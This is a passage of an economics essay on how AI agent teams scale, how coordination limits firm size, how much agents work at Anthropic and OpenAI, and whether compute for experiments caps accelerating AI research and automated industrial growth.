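The tests above compare a team with a single agent. Other researchers have measured how results change as more agents are added, and found that most of the benefit comes from the first few. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents worked separately on the same task and only the best result counted. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents did.

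Small teams did better. When the researchers divided 100 agents into equal teams, teams of intermediate size performed best. From 10 to 20 agents, each extra agent added about twice as much to the score when the agents worked in parallel teams as when they worked alone. Teams of ten using a small open model overtook agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the same cost. That comparison somewhat favors the teams, because it prices them by chip time, while OpenAI's token prices also have to cover the company's other costs.

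*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested Brooks's idea by having teams of agents build applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the effort. Token use doesn't measure how good the applications were, so it is only a rough guide to the best team size.

When agents work separately and only the best result counts, progress slows because each equal advantage requires multiplying the number of attempts. If one group makes 10 attempts and another makes 100, the best attempt is ten times as likely to come from the larger group. A group needs 1,000 attempts to have the same advantage over 100, and 10,000 to have it over 1,000. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents that build on their own earlier work eventually improve no faster than agents making separate attempts. Beyond that point,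 starting a new session can be a better use of compute than continuing an old one.

The output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, according to 新智元. This exponent plays the same role as λ, and the range includes 0.57, the value at which one fast copy is as good as five standard ones. Ten times as many agents would produce three to five times as much. If the pattern held for a million copies sharing one task, they would produce only about 760 to 12,000 times as much as a single copy. Nobody has tested teams close to that size, so the real number could be very different.

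None of this applies if the million copies work on unrelated tasks. Their total output is then the sum of what each copy produces, so Li and Bye's estimate needs no correction for coordination.

### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics release shows how much copies can do without working together. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It made progress on about 9% of them. Its work on each problem didn't have to fit with its work on the others.

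Mathematicians had already divided the work into thousands of open questions, each stated precisely enough for someone to work on it alone, and a correct proof of one is complete without the others. Few companies have a list of 4,000 valuable tasks that are equally separate.

A second attempt at the roughly 3,630 remaining problems would probably produce fewer results. It would yield about 340 more if each problem again had a 9% chance, but the same model is likely to fail at the same problems for the same reasons, so the number could be much lower. Mathematicians or the model could pose new problems, and the new results might help with old ones, but somebody would have to read and connect what the separate copies found.

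Imas and colleagues cite a September interview, given before the release, in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. He said that agents trained as a group readily settle into working independently instead of dividing the work. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK was an exception, since one agent found a use for an idea that another had rejected.

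### Competence, coordination and the size of firms

In *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg argue that AI will transform the economy only when agents get better at coordination as well as competence, their term for the ability to do individual tasks. Imas, who now directs research on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, and Ben Moll consider double-digit growth very unlikely soon.

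The working paper behind the essay starts from a question that the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937: why doesn't one giant firm employ everyone? Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members have more colleagues to coordinate with. In the paper's main example, a firm with m workers has:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75·m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here c is the workers' average coordination score. The middle term represents the benefit of dividing work, which is large at first and then levels off. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker is therefore highest at one particular size:

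best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If every copy becomes ten times as good at its tasks, each firm produces ten times as much but doesn't benefit from getting larger. With a competence of 1, the two equations give:

| Coordination score | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (human coders and writers) | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.78 (AI equal to the average person) | 7 | 2.9 |
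| 0.90 | 16 to 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 (human coordinators) | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

Between scores of 0.78 and 0.99, the best firm size becomes 25 times as large, but output per copy doesn't quite double. So in this example, poor coordination wastes less than half of the labor. But the model assumes that a firm of seven can make the same product as a firm of 174. Poor coordination would waste a much larger share of the labor in projects that require thousands of workers at once, such as designing an advanced chip.

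Imas and colleagues call a score above 1 supercooperative. At such a score, every additional copy makes the others more productive, and one giant AI firm could take over any market large enough to buy its output. The advantage of size might still be modest if the score is just above 1. At a score of 1.05, a firm with a million copies would get about 40% more output from each copy than a firm with a thousand.

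Current agents appear to have exponents well below 1, with measured values of 0.48 to 0.68. These correspond to a best size of roughly two to five copies in this example, though Imas and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration. Developers may be able to improve coordination through better rules as well as better models. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which Harvard researchers have agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of agent teams and finds that almost all match problems human organizations also have to solve, so a century of management research may help.

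AI could replace many people without reaching the threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, AI has a competence of 4 and its coordination score gradually rises from 0.80. When the score reaches about 0.85, firms that use only AI become cheaper than firms that use only people, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once. Each of those AI firms would have only about 11 copies, according to the formula for the best size.

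## What happened to labor inside companies that run thousands of agents

At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents now work beside almost every employee, though no large company runs on agents alone. Both companies have published figures on how much the agents do, so we can compare the amount of work with the number of people. Most other companies probably use agents far less, because employees at Anthropic and OpenAI know the models well and OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use them.

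### Six agent hours for every human hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. A summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR puts the ratio in the research departments at 19 to 1. Wilmers and colleagues used hiring records, logs of AI use, output figures, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews.

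The ratio of agent hours to employee hours is based on an assumed 40-hour work week for each employee. Agent hours are the total running time of every session an employee directs, including helper agents, so three agents running for an hour count as three hours. The total includes time spent using software tools but leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. At six agent hours per employee hour, the average employee has 240 agent hours a week, or about 1.4 agents running day and night.

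The ratio also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives a total of about 30,000 agents running at once. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so the agents they direct would average only about 5,000 at a time. The full ratio is about 36 agent hours for each human hour if 30,000 is typical at all hours, and lower if it is a peak.

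Token counts help check how much work these hours represent. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read a week of their agents' output. At their assumed 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, that is about 8.5 million tokens. If the agents use tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on METR's hour-long software tasks, they do 8.5 to 85 hours of human work a week, equivalent to 0.2 to 2 full-time employees. Newer models may need fewer tokens, which would raise the estimate, but it is still far below what one might infer from the hours.

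### How much more each employee produces

Anthropic has published several figures for the growth in its engineers' output:

| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) per engineer | 5.1-fold | December 2025 |
| Code per quarter, as of June 2026 | 8-fold | 2021–2025 |
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | More than 45-fold | 2024 |

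The second figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the third from the company's October 2026 securities filing. Infobae reported that Anthropic also said in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figures don't contradict one another because they cover different periods and use different units, but none of them measures the code's value.

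Agents make it cheap to write code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This work included useful but minor things such as interactive dashboards and small fixes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed on its blog that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI writes 90% of their code, because much of that code has little value.

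In that 2025 survey, employees thought AI made them 50% more productive. By 2026 they thought it made them four times as productive. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat smaller, and that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the fourfold figure. People are poor judges of such gains. METR found that experienced programmers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI had helped them.

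Wilmers and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of agents from everything else that changed at the company. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They measured how each person's output changed and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Engineers wrote much more code after adopting agents, but they chose when to start, and some may have started because a new project needed a lot of code.

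The additional code does not seem to be worse. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase, and found that engineers deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates. However, poor code can also survive because nobody reads it again.

Anthropic's September measurements cover more than coding. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. People still supervised the work, and the company rated none of it as fully autonomous.

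The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of what 26% could add. Suppose Claude could do unlimited amounts of that work, and employees moved to the remaining 74%. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output would rise to at most:

(1 / 0.74)² ≈ 1.8 times its former level

A fourfold gain would therefore require Claude to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

### Fewer junior hires at a growing company

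Junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

The company itself roughly tripled in size over the past year. If its technical departments tripled too, they now employ about twice as many junior people as before:

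3 × 14% / 21% = 2

The figures show a change in who gets hired, but total employment is still growing. A famous company can also attract more experienced applicants, which would lower the junior share even without AI. But the junior share of nontechnical hires barely changed, which makes AI a more likely explanation.

Managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on specialized technical knowledge. One problem with this, according to Hochstein (2026) in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, is that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of people who can supervise agents.

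After adjusting for inflation, Anthropic's revenue per employee is two to four times what Google's and Meta's were at the same age. This figure mostly reflects demand for Claude and excludes the cost of the chips that run it, so it is a poor measure of how much labor the agents have replaced.

Outsiders cannot check most of these results because Anthropic released only totals and charts. It published the employment study shortly before an expected stock market listing. Researchers questioned its motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which cites the Guardian. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor its main measurements.

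### OpenAI's employees and everyone else

OpenAI has studied how people use Codex, its tool for delegating work to agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compare the company's own employees with users at other organizations and people with personal accounts. These figures are for June 2026:

| | OpenAI employees | Other organizations | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
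| Codex's share of tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions for a task that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The second column makes outside organizations look more advanced than they are. Only 17.3% of their users had tried Codex in the previous four weeks, but that minority used it heavily. At OpenAI, nearly 29% of Codex users ran five or more agents simultaneously at some point during the week.

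Johnston and colleagues argue that people with the same model would use it in similar ways if only the model's ability mattered. The large differences in use suggest that a company also has to give agents access to its files, train its staff and decide who checks the work. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff changed quickly once the company pushed them to, with Codex's share of their tokens rising from about 20% in early April to about 75% a month later. But OpenAI's employees have no usage limits and work close to the people who build the tool, advantages that other companies cannot easily copy.

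People are also giving agents longer tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An automated classifier estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the figures don't show whether Codex completed the work. The share could also rise because users each make more requests, even if the typical request is no longer than before.

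Token output has grown even faster. From November 2025 to June 2026, it rose 13-fold for the median legal employee at OpenAI and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. Part of the increase came from switching from a chatbot to agents, which write many more tokens as they work, so a 13-fold rise in tokens does not mean that legal employees did 13 times as much work.

Agent use looks more modest when measured by running time. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, while those of an employee at the 99th percentile ran for about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. At Anthropic's ratio of six to one, the average employee would have 48 agent hours per eight-hour workday. Some of the gap may arise because heavy users raise the average more than the median, and because Anthropic's figure is two months newer and includes helper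 agents. Even so, an average that close to OpenAI's top 1% suggests that the two companies count agent time differently.

As The Next Web notes, OpenAI sells the product whose success it is measuring. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a test by an outside user, a researcher named Hall, who had Codex update an old paper with new data and then hired a graduate student to audit the work. Codex did much of it correctly but missed some data and miscoded some of the rest. Hall concluded that Codex needed close supervision from someone with doctoral-level training.

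### Whether human attention is now the scarce input

Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of the time in an interactive session waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, a model that responded instantly would make these sessions only 1.25 times faster:

1 / 0.8 = 1.25

Unlike an idle employee, however, a waiting agent draws no salary, and the chips can serve someone else in the meantime. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The share would also rise if people left sessions open while they did other things. So the 80% shows that people are the slowest part of these sessions, but it doesn't measure how much valuable work the company loses.

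The time it would take to read everything the agents write is stronger evidence that attention is scarce:

| Department | Hours to read one week of an employee's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers do not have time to read most of what their agents produce, so they have to rely on tests, summaries and other agents. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone. Another engineer set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests.

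Managing agents has become a substantial part of the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of Claude sessions (not of employees' working time) devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Technical employees who manage nobody also spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth, but people may also need to talk more when their remaining work is mainly decisions.

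Human attention is scarce at Anthropic, but the company has found ways to use much less of it for each piece of work. Commits per engineer have risen 5.1-fold, so unless engineers work longer hours, they now spend on average at most about a fifth as much time on each commit. How far this can continue depends on how much work people can leave unread before serious mistakes get through.

Counting agents' work, labor hours per employee have risen much more than output per employee. Anthropic's agents work at least six times as many hours as its employees, but useful work per employee has probably grown less than fourfold, and possibly less than twofold. The company also keeps hiring, even though it has better access to its agents than any customer does. If agents could already replace whole employees, it would have little reason to triple its staff.

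Agents still spend time waiting when no people are involved. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which one agent managed others as they built features for an iPhone app, with no person involved. They finished 11 features in 14.6 hours, but the model was working only 26% of the time. Much of the rest went to building and testing the app. An instant model would have made the work about 1.35 times faster. After Blahunka changed the process, the next run produced twice as many features.

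## AI research with many more researchers and limited experiments

Copied workers could first multiply themselves in AI research, because better algorithms let the same chips run more digital researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, this feedback makes progress keep accelerating if λ is greater than 1 − φ. But that condition leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas by training and running models.

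### When better algorithms would feed on themselves

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiments to the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is the compute it uses for experiments, L is its research labor, and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labor into a single amount of research effort:

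F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much experiments matter compared with labor, and σ (sigma) measures how easily extra labor can replace experiments. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Once AI can do everything human researchers do, labor also depends on the algorithms:

L = H + A · C / c

H is the number of human researchers, C is the compute for running digital ones, and c is the compute that one digital researcher needs when A is 1. Whitfill and Wu hold the staff and chips fixed and ask when A would grow explosively. The last column of this table is a new calculation with λ = 1, φ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. With these values, λ/(1 − φ) is 1.25, slightly above 1, which is consistent with the software evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite.

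| σ | Condition for runaway improvement | Long-run change in the rate of improvement when algorithms get 10 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Rises by 58% |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Falls by half |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Falls by 84% |

In all three cases, algorithms that are 10 times better make the next proportional improvement about 6.3 times harder to find. When σ is above 1, ten times as many digital researchers eventually do ten times as much research, which more than offsets the added difficulty. When σ is 1, they multiply research effort by only the square root of 10, or about 3.2, so progress slows. Progress would keep accelerating in this case only if γ were below 0.2. When σ is below 1, the number of experiments caps research effort, so adding researchers eventually has no effect.

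Runaway improvement is still possible when σ is below 1 if φ is greater than 1. But then a fixed group of human researchers could cause it without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A company that kept buying chips could keep improving its algorithms in any of these cases, though when σ is below 1 the supply of chips would determine how fast they improved.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

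Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how AI companies spend their money. A company can get more research done by paying for people or for computing. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, it will buy more computing per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee as before, and a company with a σ of 2.58 uses six times as much as before.

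The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and 11 come from DeepMind. Measuring compute in arithmetic operations gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking could easily replace experiments.

However, the same number of operations allows fewer realistic tests as models get larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also count near-frontier experiments, dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its main models. This gives a σ of −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value that would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

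The same spending can support both results. Suppose computing gets 10 times cheaper while the newest model needs 100 times as much of it, so a full-scale test costs 10 times more. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If we measure what they bought in operations, they bought more of something that was getting cheaper, which suggests it was a good replacement for staff. If we measure it in full-scale tests, they spent more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

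The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, although the method is supposed to measure how companies change that number. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the model's close fit is partly a result of the assumption.

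The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as similar, but thinking can replace experiments only if the true value is above 1, and 0.89 is below that (though too close to be sure). If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models should have made no difference, but it changed the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10.

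Both estimates use headcounts that include non-research staff and wages taken partly from job postings. Companies may also have bought more chips because larger models worked better, regardless of chip prices. With so little data, neither estimate is a good reason to expect runaway improvement or to rule it out.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Davidson, whose post on compute bottlenecks Whitfill and Wu cite, argues that better researchers get more from each experiment. They can choose more promising ideas, test them on small models and stop a run as soon as it is clearly failing.

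Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a factor, x, for how far researchers can scale down their experiments. If they can learn as much from an AI model one thousandth the size of the newest one, x is 1,000, and the same chips allow 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Davidson's argument requires x to keep rising as digital researchers get better, because a high but fixed x multiplies the number of experiments only once, which isn't enough for runaway improvement.

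The counterargument is that researchers eventually have to test new algorithms at full scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithm that was good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. If full-scale tests use a tenth of research compute, Amdahl's law limits the gain from better small experiments to tenfold. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit if a company uses them to train a more capable model, because a full-scale test then needs as much compute as before.

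In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models use a limited number of experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and gave each participant 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Participants described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them, so scores didn't depend on programming skill. At least two human experts attempted each task, 24 in all, and the paper compared the AI models with the best expert result on each.

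Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as these best experts. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. Each attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including chips, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

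This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, so newer models reach an expert's result much sooner. But the models' final scores after the full 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace computing. They had Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting. It became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. This directly supports Davidson's argument, though the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which would let them skip some. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

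TasteVal can't show whether researchers still need full-scale experiments, because every task fits on one chip and has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be confident in the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the submissions they examined from either the models or the experts.

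The experts and models in TasteVal worked on problems that someone else had chosen, but choosing a poor problem wastes experiments, however efficiently a model runs them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' judgments 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete methods. This test may underrate the models, because a proposal can be good even if nobody published it that year.

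### Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast

The best evidence on the overall speed of AI research comes from one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked for eleven weeks with access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

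Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

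METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as before because of AI alone:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

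Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to σ. Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers, where AI researchers can most easily measure their own progress, so the finding may not apply to abilities that are harder to test.

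### How much extra labor produced the speed-up

In principle, we could infer σ by comparing the growth in research labor with the speed-up it caused. Experiments are probably a tight limit if doubling the pace of research took 20 times as much labor, but they barely matter if it took only three times as much.

The main difficulty is measuring the labor. Agents have multiplied the hours of labor in Anthropic's research departments by 20, but their token use suggests that useful labor has at most tripled. In the company's 2026 survey, employees estimated a fourfold gain.

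Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, starts from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa then uses a formula that gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, the productivity gain speeds up research 1.77-fold, close to METR's later estimate. But if AI writes wordier code for the same functions, as an earlier METR experiment suggested, researchers might be only about twice as productive.

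Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the speed-up in AI progress to the increase in research labor. Better algorithms and more training compute both improve models, so if only algorithmic progress sped up, it must be two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Assuming that labor and experiments are equally important and σ is 1, researchers' output must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of that speed-up. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

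Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. But people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and the 12-fold figure is three times what employees reported in the survey. Cotra's estimate also isn't evidence for the value of σ, because it assumes one.

The next table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to show how much research speeds up if only labor increases. It gives labor and experiments equal weight and assumes no duplication penalty:

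| σ | 3 times the labor | 20 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 166 |

If useful labor has tripled, a speed-up of 1.7 is compatible with every row, given how uncertain METR's estimate is. If useful labor has risen 20-fold, the same speed-up suggests a σ of about 0.5. The comparison therefore depends mostly on what we count as labor, and Anthropic has not published a reliable measure of it. Even a good measure would not settle the long-run question, because values of σ that give similar results today give very different ones with 1,000 times the labor.

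The speed-up counts against a σ near zero. At a σ of 0.3, even unlimited labor would speed up research by only 35% in this example. But AI may also have helped by making each experiment more informative, as TasteVal suggests it can. That would speed up research even if thinking couldn't replace experiments at all. METR's finding therefore fits Davidson's argument, but doesn't show that a company could do without more experiments.

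### Algorithms, compute and the size of experiments

The argument about full-scale experiments depends on the assumption that the newest models keep getting larger. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year. If a company's research compute grew that fast while its largest training runs stayed the same size, it could run nine times as many full-scale experiments after two years. These experiments still could not be run at a smaller scale, but growth in their size would no longer use up the additional chips.

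*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of slower compute growth on AI progress. Its main model leaves out labor and assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. With OpenAI's spending forecasts as input, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if past growth continued.

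Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes no feedback from digital researchers. The model also implies that AI can't improve faster unless compute grows faster. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that compute growth does not explain, so the model probably no longer describes that company well. A slowdown in chips could still delay progress, but by less than this forecast suggests if AI labor keeps growing.

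### Forecasts from the same evidence

Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model. This raised the model's probability that better experimental judgment alone could cause runaway improvement from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill in experiments on one chip grows as fast as skill in experiments on thousands. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, and also calls this the naive reading.

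Future measurements could help test these forecasts. Suppose useful research labor has tripled so far and then grows another tenfold. In the model behind the last table, research would then run about 1.9 times as fast as it did without AI if σ is 0.5, and about 8.7 times as fast if σ is 1.5. An evaluator could easily detect that difference if the company let it measure useful labor and experimental compute separately.

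## Factories, robots and energy when labor is abundant

Advances in AI research can let the same chips run more digital workers, but those workers still need machines and materials to make steel or build a house. In the short run, an economy has a fixed stock of machines, buildings, land and power plants. At first, how much extra workers add to output depends on how well they can make up for missing capital. After a few years, it depends more on how fast the economy can build more machines, buildings and power plants.

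### Ten times the labor with the same machines

Suppose that labor receives 60% of income, and capital and land receive the rest. Robots and digital workers then make every kind of labor ten times as abundant, while capital and land stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 1, output rises about fourfold:

10^0.6 ≈ 4.0

If σ is 0.5, output only slightly more than doubles:

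1 / (0.6/10 + 0.4) ≈ 2.2

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | No ceiling |

A bakery with ten times as many bakers could keep its one oven running all night and waste less dough, but the oven would still limit how many loaves they made.

By the same formula, with ten times the labor and a σ of 0.5, an extra machine adds 4.7 times as much output as it did before, while an extra worker adds about a twentieth of what one did before. Investors would build more machines because doing so would be much more profitable.

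### How quickly factories could copy themselves

An industrial explosion is growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of this growth. The estimate combines American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

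The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything. In Binder's data, $100 of capital in the best mix of industries can produce another $61 of capital a year, after replacing what wears out. At that rate, compounded continuously, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. This assumes free labor, current factory hours, and no improvement in technology.

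*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind the essay, adds other costs one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Added assumption | Years to double, current factory hours | Years to double, running day and night with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
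| New equipment waits a month to become useful, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots and computing make little difference to growth because they are a small part of this economy. Consumption matters much more. With current factory hours, it lowers growth to about 26% a year, just short of the 30% usually considered explosive. The comparison is loose because Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP.

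These production methods suit human workers at human wages. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers other methods, including some from American tables going back to 1947. When labor is cheap, a method that needs more workers but less machinery can be better. Binder's central estimate is that an economy that adapts in such ways would double every four to eight months, before accounting for consumption.

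In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of about a year. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts and Holden Karnofsky started the project behind them.

### Why China didn't double every year

China's long boom, among the fastest on record, drew on a very large supply of workers who could leave farming for factories. Yet its economy grew at about 9.5% a year and took seven and a half years to double, rather than one or two.

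A rough calculation explains most of the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, about 3.3 times yearly output in 2019. Suppose that a country with the same ratio saves 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have, and 5% of its capital wears out each year:

40% / 3.3 − 5% ≈ 7% a year

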